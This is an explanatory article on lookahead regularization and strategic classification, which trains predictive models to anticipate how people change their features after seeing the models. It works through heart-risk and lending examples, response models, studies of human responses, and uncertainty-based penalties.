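# Training predictive models that anticipate how people will act on them, so that those actions improve outcomes

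## Predictions that people use as advice

Lookahead regularization is a method for training predictive models when people are likely to change their behaviour after seeing the model. It fits the model to past outcomes, as ordinary training does, but it also estimates how people will respond and penalises the model when there is too little confidence that their actions will improve their real outcomes. Rosenfeld, Hilgard and colleagues introduced it in *From Predictions to Decisions*, a 2020 paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

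The problem comes up wherever an organisation publishes a model built to describe people, because the model then starts to influence them. A lender that explains how it scores applicants also shows them how to raise their scores. If a clinic puts a heart-risk calculator online, visitors are likely to try different answers and draw conclusions about how to live.

### Features, outcomes and a fitted model

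A predictive model f takes a person's features x, the recorded facts about them, and returns f(x), an estimate of an outcome y. In a heart model, x might include age, blood pressure, weight and weekly exercise. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat a higher y as better, so y in a heart model has to be something like a health score rather than a risk.

The simplest common model is linear:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

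Here b is a constant and each w is a coefficient, the weight on one feature. If the coefficient on weekly hours of exercise is 4, two people who differ by one hour of exercise a week but match on every other recorded feature get predictions 4 points apart.

Training means choosing the coefficients. The standard method picks those that minimize the sum of squared errors, (f(x) − y)², over past cases in which both x and y are known. Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones. Choosing coefficients by this criterion alone is called accuracy-only training.

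Regularization adds a second term to the total:

sum of squared errors + λ × R(f)

R(f) measures an undesirable property of the model, and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily that property counts. In ridge regression, a long-established example, R(f) is the sum of the squared coefficients. This pushes training towards models with small coefficients, which are less likely to have fit the noise in a small dataset. With a moderate λ, the penalty seldom outweighs a large difference in fit, so it mainly decides between models that fit about equally well.

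### Two uses of one model

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that people use f for both prediction and decisions. In prediction, f estimates y for people as they are, drawn from the same population as the past cases. In decisions, a person with features x consults f, changes some of those features, and ends up with new features x′ and a new outcome y′. The change from x to x′ is the induced action. It can involve only mutable features, which are those a person can change, such as diet or debt, but not height or age.

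Accuracy is the right test for prediction. A lender or clinic can compare f(x) with y on held-out past cases to estimate roughly how far to trust the model on the next person. Someone deciding whether to make a change needs to compare the same person before and after it, but the past cases include each person only once. A coefficient therefore summarises differences between people, and a reader who treats it as advice assumes that a person who changes will come to resemble someone who was always that way.

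That assumption can fail when the action gives someone a combination of features that hardly anyone in the data had, because past outcomes then put little constraint on f. It can also fail where data are plentiful, if a hidden confounder (an unrecorded factor that affects both the feature and the outcome) produced the difference between people. A model with either fault can still score very well on held-back cases.

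When an action prompted by a prediction raises the real outcome, the change is an improvement. An action that raises the prediction without changing the real outcome is usually called gaming, even if the person acted in good faith.

A lender might publish its model for approving first mortgages. The features are income, savings, existing debt and payment history, and y is how well the borrower repays. An applicant wants a high prediction whether or not it is accurate, because a high enough f(x′) gets her the loan. She might raise it by paying down a credit card, which plausibly leaves her better able to repay a mortgage, or by moving a debt into a relative's name for a month, which doesn't improve her finances. Most people apply for a first mortgage only once or twice, and the lender waits years to learn how each loan turned out, so it has little chance to publish a model, observe the results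 and correct it.

No approval depends on the result of an online heart-risk calculator, so a visitor has nothing to gain from a flattering number. She enters her age, weight and habits, reads the estimate, and may then change one answer to see what would happen. She acts on f because she takes it as a guide to how her own body would respond, and if it is a poor guide, her health suffers. Some publishers encourage this use. *New online calculator estimates cardiovascular disease risk* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2014) presents the school's Healthy Heart Score both as an estimate of 20-year risk and as a source of practical tips for improving the score.

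Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an organisation to keep its model secret or rely on a warning that predictions are not advice, because concerns about fairness and safety push organisations towards openness. They also expect people to go on acting on predictive models however well known the objections are. They assume this rather than show it, but the Harvard calculator suggests that the assumption is reasonable.

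### The red-wine example

Rosenfeld and colleagues imagine a patient who consults a linear model of heart-attack risk and finds a negative coefficient on alcohol. Because the model associates more alcohol with lower risk, the patient mistakenly concludes that a daily glass of red wine would help. In the preprint of the paper (Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues, 2020), a doctor draws the same conclusion on a patient's behalf. Medical training would not necessarily prevent this mistake, because the coefficient may be a correct summary of the data.

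*Lifestyle-Based Prediction Model for the Prevention of CVD* (Chiuve, Cook and colleagues, 2014) describes the Healthy Heart Score, which predicts cardiovascular disease (CVD) from age, smoking, body mass index, exercise, diet and alcohol. The researchers built it from data on 61,025 women and 34,478 men whom two long-running studies followed for up to 24 years. For women, the main alcohol term multiplies the predicted rate of disease by 0.83 for each 10 grams of alcohol a day, a little less than a small glass of wine, and a second term raises the rate again at higher intakes. In the researchers' comparison of lifestyles, the healthiest profile included 15 grams a day for women and 30 for men, and the least healthy included no alcohol. A woman who matched the healthiest profile except that she did not drink could lower her predicted risk by starting, and the researchers intended the score's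 website as a "cue to action for behavioral change".

The score predicted well for people left out of the fitting, but its alcohol term may not be good advice. In *Association of Habitual Alcohol Intake With Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, Biddinger, Emdin and colleagues (2022) examined 371,463 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Light and moderate drinkers smoked less than abstainers, weighed less, exercised more and ate more vegetables. Once the researchers adjusted for six such factors, the lower risk of high blood pressure and coronary artery disease among moderate drinkers was no longer statistically significant. When they used inherited genetic variants as a stand-in for alcohol intake, which removes much of the influence of lifestyle, drinking more was associated with more disease at every level of intake.

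The Healthy Heart Score accounts for smoking, weight, exercise and diet, and alcohol still lowers its predicted risk. *Top Things to Know* (Piano and Marcus, 2025), written for the American Heart Association, called the evidence on one or two drinks a day mixed. *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages* (Alvarez-Mon, Martínez-Urbistondo and colleagues, 2026) noted that no large randomized trial has yet comprehensively measured outcomes such as heart attacks and deaths. A daily drink may therefore be harmful, harmless or mildly useful, and the risk model's accuracy does not help to decide which.

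### Two accurate models, opposite advice

A small invented dataset shows how little accuracy may have to do with advice. Six people report their weekly hours of exercise (x₁) and glasses of wine (x₂), and each has a heart-health score y, where higher is better. Those who exercise more also tend to drink more wine; the correlation is 0.94. Two linear models compete:

Model A: f(x) = 50 + 4x₁ + 1x₂

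Model B: f(x) = 50 + 6x₁ − 1x₂

| Person | Exercise x₁ | Wine x₂ | Outcome y | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 61 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 54 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 69 | 69 | 71 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 69 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 86 | 80 | 80 |

The squared errors of model A add up to 144, an average of 24 per person, and those of model B add up to 152, an average of 25.3. Taking square roots of these averages gives a typical error of 4.9 points on the health scale for A and 5.0 for B. Model A is the least-squares solution, which accuracy-only training would return, but its typical error is smaller by little more than a tenth of a point.

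Now person 2 uses the model as advice. Both models predict 60 for her as she is, and both predict a gain from more exercise. If she adds two glasses of wine a week and changes nothing else, model A predicts 62 and model B predicts 58. The data barely distinguish the two models, because nobody in the table exercises for two hours and drinks four glasses. Only persons 3 and 4 differ in the balance of exercise and wine, so the sign of the wine coefficient depends on those two. If person 3 had scored 64 instead of 66, and person 4 had scored 71 instead of 69, model B would have been the least-squares solution and the advice about wine would have reversed.

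Real datasets have more rows and more features, and the extra features give different models more ways to be equally accurate. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect. He considered choosing the best five of 30 predictors for a linear model. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. The three equations he gives as examples share almost no variables. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting points, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives the example closest to the table above, with two classifiers that agree on every training example but disagree about whether x₁ or x₂ matters.

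*Application of a Lifestyle-Based Score to Predict Cardiovascular Risk in African Americans* (Sotos-Prieto, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared the Healthy Heart Score with a model that used age alone, in 3,041 people in Jackson, Mississippi. Both had a C-statistic of 0.74, which is roughly the share of pairs of people in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who falls ill first. The Healthy Heart Score did better among participants under 52, with 0.67 against 0.61. But a publisher choosing by the C-statistic for the whole group could have picked either model, even though only the Healthy Heart Score gives readers guidance they can act on, about smoking, diet, exercise and alcohol.

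### Choosing among accurate models

Many researchers treat such ties between equally accurate models as a defect. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) develops ways to make these models agree, on the grounds that a person's prediction should not depend on which one an organisation happened to pick. *Position: Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin and colleagues, 2024) is more positive, arguing that a wide choice of good models lets a designer meet other goals, such as fairness, without losing performance.

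The main idea behind lookahead regularization fits the second view. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat the trade-off between accuracy and the quality of people's decisions as a problem of model selection. If several models predict about equally well but would lead people to act differently, a designer can choose the one whose induced actions are more likely to help. Regularization suits this problem because a penalty can decide between models with nearly equal error. In the table, model A's average squared error is 1.3 lower than model B's. A penalty of 2 on model A and none on model B would bring the totals to 26 and 25.3, so training would return model B.

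The six rows alone could not justify that penalty. Justifying it would take evidence about wine from elsewhere, or data on more people with unusual combinations of exercise and drinking. Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate their penalty from the training data and from assumptions about how people respond and how outcomes depend on features, so the choice of model can be no better than those assumptions. Sometimes there is no near-tie to exploit because the accurate models all encourage the same unhelpful action. Better decisions then require worse predictions, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up.

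A model is penalized unless the actions it induces are sufficiently certain to leave people at least as well off as before. An action that would probably help can therefore still be penalized if the data don't rule out harm with enough certainty. Once the actions are certain enough, the penalty is zero, whatever the size of the expected gain.

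## How people respond to a published model

A designer who uses lookahead regularization has to predict, during training, what people will do once the model is public. This takes a response model, a rule that turns a person's present features x into the features x′ she will have after seeing f. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the following rule:

x′ = x + ηΓ(∇f(x))

The gradient ∇f(x) gives, for each feature, the rate at which the prediction rises as that feature increases from its current value. The mask Γ sets this rate to zero for features people cannot change, and the step size η ≥ 0 sets how far people move. To raise their predictions, people change each feature they can in proportion to how strongly it affects the prediction.

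Suppose a health score depends on weekly hours of exercise (x₁) and age (x₂):

f(x) = 90 + 3x₁ − 0.5x₂

A 60-year-old who exercises for two hours has a predicted score of 66. Because the model is linear, its gradient is (3, −0.5) for everyone. With η = 0.5 and no mask, the rule would increase her exercise by an hour and a half and reduce her age by three months. The mask changes the gradient to (3, 0), so she moves from (2, 60) to (3.5, 60) and her predicted score rises to 70.5.

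The designer chooses both the mask Γ and the step size η. The mask records only which features people can change, not whether changing them affects the outcome. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that an expert could set η, but its meaning depends on the units of each feature. If the same model recorded exercise in minutes, the coefficient would be 0.05, and with η = 0.5 people would be predicted to exercise only 1.5 more seconds a week. A designer therefore has to settle the scale of every feature before choosing η.

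The rule also changes each feature separately, but changing one feature can change others. For example, more exercise may also lower a person's weight and blood pressure. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) studies responses in which effort on one feature affects others. Also, x′ does not record how a feature changed. An applicant's recorded debt falls whether she repays it or moves it into a relative's name. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) treats the choice between improving and deceiving as part of the response.

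### Weighing benefit against cost

Most work on strategic classification, which aims to keep classifiers accurate although people alter their features to get a favourable result, starts from a more calculating person. She considers every set of features z she could have and picks the one that maximizes

f(z) − c(x, z)

where c(x, z) is the cost of changing from x to z. This is her best response. As *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* points out, computer scientists took over the perfectly informed maximizer from economics, although behavioural economists question it.

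For a linear model, the two rules can agree exactly. Suppose that changing any feature by an amount d costs d²/(2η). When a person who wants a higher prediction has changed feature j by d, one more unit adds the feature's coefficient wⱼ to the prediction and costs about d/η. She therefore stops at d = ηwⱼ, which is the gradient step. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) lets the costs differ between features and between people. In the simplest case, each feature then changes by its coefficient divided by its own cost, so if two features have the same coefficient, people change the easier one more.

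People may respond very differently to the same linear model if we change the assumptions about how much effort it takes to change each feature. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, work through several such assumptions for a classifier that accepts everyone above a threshold. If each further unit of change takes as much effort as the last, a rational person works only on the feature with the highest coefficient per unit of effort. People already above the threshold or too far below it do nothing, and those in between change just enough to pass. The gradient step, by contrast, has every applicant make the same change, including one who was certain to get the loan. It therefore suits a heart-risk calculator, where a better number is always welcome, better than a decision with a cut-off.

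With a curved model, the rules give different results even when all costs are equal. Let f(x) = 50 + 12x − x² be the predicted score for x hours of exercise, which peaks at six hours. At two hours, the score is 70 and the slope is 8. With η = 1, the gradient step takes a person from two hours to ten, past the peak, where the score is 70 again. The maximizer with the matching cost stops at about 4.7 hours, with a score of 84.

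Rosenfeld and colleagues chose the gradient step mostly because it is feasible to compute. Training adjusts f many times, and after each adjustment it must calculate where everyone in the data would now move and how that would change if f changed slightly. The gradient step is a single formula, while a best response requires solving a separate optimization problem for each person. They add that existing software techniques could build rational responses into training, and that the framework accepts any differentiable response rule, meaning one where x′ varies smoothly enough for training to follow its slope. They also interpret the gradient step as the behaviour of people with limited powers of reasoning, who treat the model as a straight line near their present position.

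### Responses to non-linear classifiers

Researchers are still working on how to compute best responses to non-linear models. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) considers yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful slope because the decision jumps at the threshold. A common workaround replaces the decision with the continuous score behind it and has each simulated person change gradually to increase that score minus the cost of the change. The paper tests this on a linear example where the exact answer is known. Some simulated people went too far past the threshold, and others didn't move even though the benefit of crossing exceeded the cost.

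Their alternative looks for the change that gets a person over the threshold with the least effort, and leaves her where she is if that effort is more than acceptance is worth. The procedure attaches a penalty to each condition, raises it for as long as the condition fails, and adjusts the proposed change in response. It reproduced the exact answer in the linear example. For a general neural network, it may settle on a change that takes less effort than similar changes but more than the best one available.

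The choice of method made a large difference on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting whether people will soon be in financial distress. For one type of neural network, trained without regard to responses, the climbing method found a successful change for 27% of people and the newer method found one for 80%. Training against the more exact responses brought a modest benefit. A standard network classified 73.6% of people correctly before they responded and 50.0% after. A network trained to expect the responses scored 62.5% and 54.3%, about 11 points lower before people responded and 4 points higher after. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, found that neural networks flexible enough to fit any pattern in fixed data lose that ability once people respond to them, and better computation cannot remove this limit.

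### What people did when they saw the weights

These methods compute what an ideal respondent would do. In September 2024 Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how close real people come to that ideal. They recruited 100 participants online and asked each to advise a relative on preparing a college application. A complete and accurate bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application. Participants had ten hours to divide between the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and any further hour by 1.

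The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either two parts (resume and cover letter) or four (those plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile), with either balanced or unbalanced weights.

| Condition | Optimal answer | All ten hours on one part | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, balanced | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four parts, balanced | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two parts, unbalanced | 5 | 3 | 16 |
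| Four parts, unbalanced | 1 | 1 | 22 |

The balanced conditions are a weak test, because anyone who ignored the chart and split the time evenly got the right answer. In the unbalanced conditions, where the weights mattered, 6 of 48 people answered optimally. When there were two parts to divide the time between, the best plan was eight hours on the resume and two on the cover letter, and participants on average spent 2.13 hours too few on the resume. When there were four, the best plan was eight hours on the interview, and participants on average spent 4.11 hours too few on it. Eighteen of the 24 people in the four-part condition spent time on the LinkedIn profile, though every hour they spent there would have helped more elsewhere.

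Ebrahimi and colleagues think most of this happens because people perceive large weights as smaller than they are and small weights as larger. In a two-feature example with the same schedule of returns, they give the resume a weight of 0.78 and the cover letter 0.22. After four hours on the resume, a fifth adds 0.78 × 2.5 = 1.95 points to the overall score, while an hour on the cover letter adds 0.22 × 5 = 1.1. But someone who thinks the resume's weight is a little under two-thirds will switch to the cover letter at that point and finish with six hours on the resume and four on the letter, close to the average participant's split. The researchers acknowledge that people could give similar answers simply because they don't want to neglect any feature. Some participants also seem to have been trying to raise their weakest score. In the balanced conditions, everyone who answered wrongly spent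 too long on the resume, which started with the lowest score.

With these weights, the gradient step would raise the resume's score 3.5 times as much as the cover letter's. The optimal plan is close to that ratio, raising the resume's score by 30 points and the cover letter's by 10. The six-and-four split raises them by 25 and 20, yet it increases the overall score by 23.9 points, compared with 25.6 for the optimal plan. People can therefore get most of the predicted gain while making a very different set of changes. This difference matters for lookahead training because the penalty depends on where people end up.

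The study is small, with about 25 people in each condition, and its participants gave hypothetical advice for hourly pay. They also received a clearer account of the model than most applicants see. The study did not test whether borrowers and patients act on real scores at all.

A larger experiment points the same way. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, collected 27,600 answers from 340 people about an AI model that classified wines or mushrooms. Participants saw an approximate explanation of the model as weights, a decision tree or both. They were better at working out the model's prediction than at changing one attribute to reverse it. In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud through these tasks. Some calculated the change they needed from the weights, while others moved the attribute with the largest weight until the change felt big enough. Others repeated whatever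 they had done the time before, which the researchers' later analysis found least effective. The experiment did not test whether people spread their effort as the gradient step predicts, because the task allowed only one change.

People also differ in what they are prepared to change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied how people respond to credit rejections. It varied how much change an option required and looked for the point at which participants switched to another option or refused both. These limits differed between people and between features. When participants chose between suggested changes, they picked the one fitted to their own priorities 80.2% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues' framework can handle individual differences, but only if the designer knows what they are.

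### When training expects the wrong response

The lookahead penalty depends on how certain the outcome is at the predicted x′. If people move to a different point, the designer has checked an action that nobody takes. Person 2 in the earlier table exercises for two hours and drinks two glasses of wine a week. Under model A, with η = 0.5, the gradient step takes her to four hours and two and a half glasses. Person 4 is close to that point, so the data offer some evidence about how she would fare. But if she finds wine easier than exercise and only adds two glasses, she arrives at a combination that nobody in the data had. The penalty could be zero at the first point while the model still encourages a risky change at the second. A designer may also sacrifice accuracy to discourage an action that hardly anyone would have taken.

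In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers solely to stay accurate, on the assumption that people would respond rationally. They then simulated people who fear losses more than they value gains, judge their chances only roughly and overestimate small ones. On a credit dataset, accuracy fell from 76.1% with rational people to 69.5% with biased ones. The classifier rejected some qualified people because training had raised its threshold to offset gaming that never happened, and it accepted some unqualified people who changed more than rational people would have.

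A classifier trained to account for such biases reached 82.4% with the biased population. This test favoured the classifier, because the simulated people had the same kinds of bias that its training assumed. On an income dataset where the simulated people were rational, the classifier trained for biased responses scored 75.3%, while the one trained for rational responses scored 78.5%. A psychologically richer response model is therefore not safer in itself, and the designer still needs evidence about how the people in question behave.

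### Learning the response from data

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones, as some digital lenders' apps do. In randomly chosen weeks, it offered them money to change one behaviour, such as making more calls, and the researchers used the results to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Participants could change their texts more easily than their calls, and their outgoing communication more easily than their incoming. The researchers then trained decision rules that took this difficulty into account, and paid participants according to whether the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Telling participants how a rule worked reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average, and that of the new rules by about 8%.

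Cost estimates can be useful even when they are imperfect. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how standard methods can fail, ordinary least squares had a squared error of 3,961 once people responded. Their method had an error of 1.9 with the true costs, and 10.8 with cost estimates that were double the true values and ignored interactions between features.

Lookahead training could include a similar correction. The misperception that Ebrahimi and colleagues describe runs in a consistent direction, so a designer could estimate the weights people perceive and use them in place of the true gradient. That should bring the predicted x′ closer to the average response. It would improve predictions for individuals less, since participants responded differently to the same chart. Some chose the optimal plan, a few put all their time into one part, and most spread their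 time too widely.

Applicants may also start taking advice from chatbots. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated applicants who asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 how to improve their chances of getting a loan, a job or a place at law school. On average, following the advice raised scores about as much as the best-response model predicted, or more. But the advice spread effort more evenly across features than that model predicted, and it varied more from person to person. No human applicants took part, so the study doesn't show how closely people would follow such advice. If they do follow it, a response model that a lender fitted before its applicants began asking chatbots could wrongly predict what many of them will do.

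Lookahead training needs data that is harder to collect than the data from Kenya. Björkegren and colleagues studied behaviour that people can change within a week, whereas changes in debt or diet can take months. They also excluded features that affect the outcome itself, which are the ones a lender or clinic would most like people to improve. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) addresses designers who must commit to a single classifier without knowing how hard it is for people to change their features, and who cannot find out by releasing one model after another. The lender with the first-mortgage model is in much the same position.

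## Training with a penalty for actions that fail to help

A response model predicts the features x′ that each person in the data would have after acting on the predictive model. Training also requires an estimate of the resulting outcome, y′, which nobody can observe until people have acted. Lookahead regularization therefore makes a cautious estimate of y′ for each person and penalizes the predictive model when that estimate is lower than the person's recorded outcome.

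### From squared error to the lookahead penalty

The most direct way to bring people's actions into accuracy-only training is to let f predict the result of each action too, and to add a penalty on the average predicted decline to the squared error:

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (y − f(x′))

Rosenfeld and colleagues print the difference in reverse, as f(x′) − y. This must be a mistake, because a higher y is better and the printed version would penalize a model for predicting gains.

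They discuss this penalty but reject it, and a linear model illustrates the problem. The gradient step changes each mutable feature by η times its coefficient, so f predicts that everyone gains η times the sum of the squared coefficients on those features. That sum is never negative, so every linear model predicts that its own advice will work. Models A and B in the earlier table have wine coefficients of +1 and −1. With η = 0.5, model A predicts that people gain half a point by drinking half a glass more a week, and model B predicts the same gain from drinking half a glass less. The penalty treats the two pieces of advice alike. It also falls whenever the coefficients grow in magnitude, whether or not the data support the change.

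A more flexible model can make larger errors. If people's actions move them to where the data are sparse, f can curve upwards there with almost no increase in squared error. The penalty is then low in training, even though real outcomes at x′ may be poor.

Even a correct average would leave a problem. An action that raises a person's expected outcome may still carry a sizeable chance of harm, which Rosenfeld and colleagues consider unsafe for something like heart-attack risk. They replace the average with a requirement about confidence:

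average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × share of people for whom P[y′ ≥ y] < τ

P[y′ ≥ y] is the probability that the person ends up at least as well off as before, and τ is the confidence the designer requires, such as 0.95.

Training cannot use this version directly. Nobody knows the probability, and a count of people gives training no direction, because a small change in f usually leaves the count exactly where it was. Rosenfeld and colleagues get round both difficulties with a second model, g, which returns an uncertainty interval [ℓ′, u′] for the outcome at x′. If y′ has at most a 1 − τ chance of falling below ℓ′, and ℓ′ is at least y, then the person meets the requirement. If ℓ′ is lower than y, the gap between them measures how far she is from meeting it. This gives the objective they train with:

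sum of (f(x) − y)² + λ × sum of max(0, y − ℓ′)

The second sum is the lookahead regularization term. It uses the lower end of the interval, ℓ′, but not the upper end, u′. An interval that contains y′ 95% of the time usually leaves out 2.5% on each side, so requiring ℓ′ ≥ y means requiring 97.5% confidence that y′ ≥ y. A designer who wants exactly 95% can use a 90% interval that leaves out 5% on each side.

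Adding up gaps is easier than counting people, but one person who falls short by 0.30 adds as much to the total as ten people who each fall short by 0.03. A small total gap therefore does not ensure that at least a share τ of the population improves, which is what Rosenfeld and colleagues want.

### The penalty in numbers

Suppose a woman's recorded health score is 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. One candidate model would lead her to an action with the interval [0.42, 0.80], and another to an action with the interval [0.55, 0.65]. The penalty is 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08 for the wide interval and zero for the narrow one, even though the narrow interval has a lower midpoint (0.60 against 0.61).

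The result depends on τ. Assume that both lower bounds are for τ = 0.95 and that her possible outcomes follow a normal distribution around each midpoint. Other values of τ then give these penalties:

| τ | Lower bound, wide interval | Penalty | Lower bound, narrow interval | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0 |
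| 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0 |

The action with the wide interval has about an 83% chance of leaving her at least as well off, so a designer would accept it if they required 80% confidence but not if they required 90%.

The choice between the two models also depends on λ. Suppose everyone in the data is like this woman, and the average squared error is 0.040 for the model with the wide interval and 0.042 for the model with the narrow one. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.0408 and 0.042, so training returns the more accurate model. The choice changes at λ = 0.025, and with λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.048 and 0.042, so training returns the safer model.

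That value depends on the scale of the outcome. If the same health score ran from 0 to 100, the squared errors would be 10,000 times larger but the penalties only 100 times larger, so the choice would change at λ = 2.5. A designer therefore cannot copy λ from one application to another, and has to try several values and examine the resulting models.

The formula can also penalize a model when people change nothing, because it treats y′ as a new draw from the outcomes of people with features x′, even if x′ is the same as x. Suppose that people with this woman's features have outcomes averaging 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If g reflects that variation, its lower bound at τ = 0.95 is 0.34. A model that leads her to change nothing then incurs a penalty of 0.16, and the penalty is 0.31 for someone with the same features who scored 0.65. In reality, people who change nothing would probably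 keep much of whatever made their outcomes better or worse than average.

An action has to raise the woman's expected outcome by about 0.16 to bring the penalty to zero, assuming the spread stays the same. A perfectly safe improvement of 0.03 would still leave a penalty of 0.13. The penalty can therefore favour large changes over small ones, provided that g predicts that they will help and the spread doesn't grow much. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a related effect, in which f must make more "effort" to guarantee improvement where the intervals are wide.

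### Why a separate model judges the actions

If f supplied its own lower bounds, training could reduce the penalty by raising those bounds at x′ instead of leading people to better actions. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore keep g fixed while they update f. f can then lower the penalty only by moving people to points x′ where g's lower bounds are higher.

This separation removes the easiest way to lower the penalty without improving outcomes, but training can still exploit g's errors. Wherever g is too optimistic, the penalty is too low, so training can push f toward predictions that lead people there. The risk is greater because Rosenfeld and colleagues fit f and g to data from the same people. If the few heavy exercisers in the data happened to be unusually healthy, both models would overestimate the benefits of heavy exercise.

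In the later paper *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to stay accurate when people's actions can change their real outcomes. They also separate their data, using 45% of each dataset to estimate how outcomes depend on features and a different 45% to train the classifier. Their bound on the classifier's error includes a term for the largest error in the outcome estimate across all the feature values people could move to. Separating the data prevents chance patterns from affecting both models in the same way, but it leaves fewer cases for each, which would be a drawback for a dataset of a few hundred people.

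Since g already estimates the results of actions, a designer might prefer to publish those estimates directly. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly saw no need for one model to both predict outcomes and guide actions, and thought an organisation could publish a prediction tool together with a separate causal analysis of what people should change. That would avoid any loss of accuracy, but it would help only if people followed the analysis and ignored what the prediction tool implied, which Rosenfeld and colleagues do not expect. They also do not present g as a causal analysis. It learns from the same kind of past records as f, and it is valid for judging actions only under the covariate shift assumption, that the chance of each outcome given the features stays the same when people change their features.

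### Estimating the interval

Rosenfeld and colleagues use two established methods to fit g. Bootstrapping starts by drawing a new dataset at random from the original one, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. It fits a model to this dataset and repeats the process k times. At any point x, the k models have an average prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the interval is

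[μ(x) − zσ(x), μ(x) + zσ(x)]

where z comes from the normal distribution and depends on τ. For a lower bound with 95% confidence, z is 1.645. A variant keeps everyone's features and varies the outcomes instead, by fitting one model, collecting its errors and adding randomly chosen errors back in.

The k models make similar predictions where there is plenty of data and tend to differ where there is little, so the interval widens when f moves people into regions with little data. But the interval describes uncertainty about the average outcome, and individual outcomes vary much more. Suppose 100 people have the same features, and their outcomes average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The averages of the redrawn datasets will have a standard deviation of only about 0.01. The bootstrap lower bound is therefore about 0.58, although one person in twenty will have an outcome below 0.44.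 A model could avoid the penalty with this g and still lead many people to act in ways that leave them worse off.

Quantile regression estimates the variation between individuals directly. The q quantile of a set of outcomes is the value that a share q of them fall below. A lower bound held with confidence τ is the 1 − τ quantile, so for τ = 0.95, g has to find the value that 5% of outcomes fall below. It does this by minimizing an uneven penalty on its errors:

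(1 − τ) × (y − ℓ) if y is above ℓ

τ × (ℓ − y) if y is below ℓ

With τ = 0.95, each unit of error adds 0.05 to the loss when the outcome is above the bound and 0.95 when it is below. Raising the bound slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.05 per unit for each person above it and increases it by 0.95 per unit for each person below it. The two effects balance when 5% of people are below the bound, because 0.05 × 95 equals 0.95 × 5. The pseudocode in the preprint by Rosenfeld and colleagues uses τ where the lower bound needs 1 − τ. Following it literally would give a bound that 95% of outcomes fall below.

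Quantile regression captures how much individuals vary, which bootstrapping does not, but a single fitted quantile model still gives a definite prediction for inputs unlike any in the data. Bootstrapping can reveal a lack of data, but only when its models disagree. If they are all linear and the true relationship curves downwards beyond the data, they may agree closely on a prediction that is much too high.

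### Weighting the data towards the moved population

Either kind of g needs to be right about people at x′. The outcomes available for training belong to people at x, and an interval that works for one population can fail for the other. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains this with two groups, one much easier to predict than the other. If the easy group is more common in the data than among the people the intervals are for, the intervals will be too narrow. (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) is a textbook treatment of a method that sets an interval's width from a model's errors on cases kept out of its fitting.)

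Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used data on aircraft wing noise to measure how a change in the mix of cases affects prediction intervals. They built intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time, and these did so for 90.2% of new cases from the same population. The figure fell to 82.2% when the researchers changed the mix of cases, and rose to 90.8% when they weighted the original data to match the new mix.

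Lookahead training uses the same kind of correction, called importance weighting. Let p(x) be how common features x are in the original population, and p′(x) how common they are after people have moved. The importance weight is the ratio

w(x) = p′(x) / p(x)

The designer wants g to have a low average loss L in the moved population. Under the covariate shift assumption, the chance of outcome y given x is p(y | x) in both populations, so the average can be rewritten:

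average of L after people move = ∫∫ L × p(y | x) × p′(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ [p′(x) / p(x)] × L × p(y | x) × p(x) dy dx

= average of w(x) × L in the original population

The middle line multiplies and divides by p(x), and the designer can get every quantity in the last line from the original data. To fit g for people at x′, the designer multiplies each original person's loss by that person's weight.

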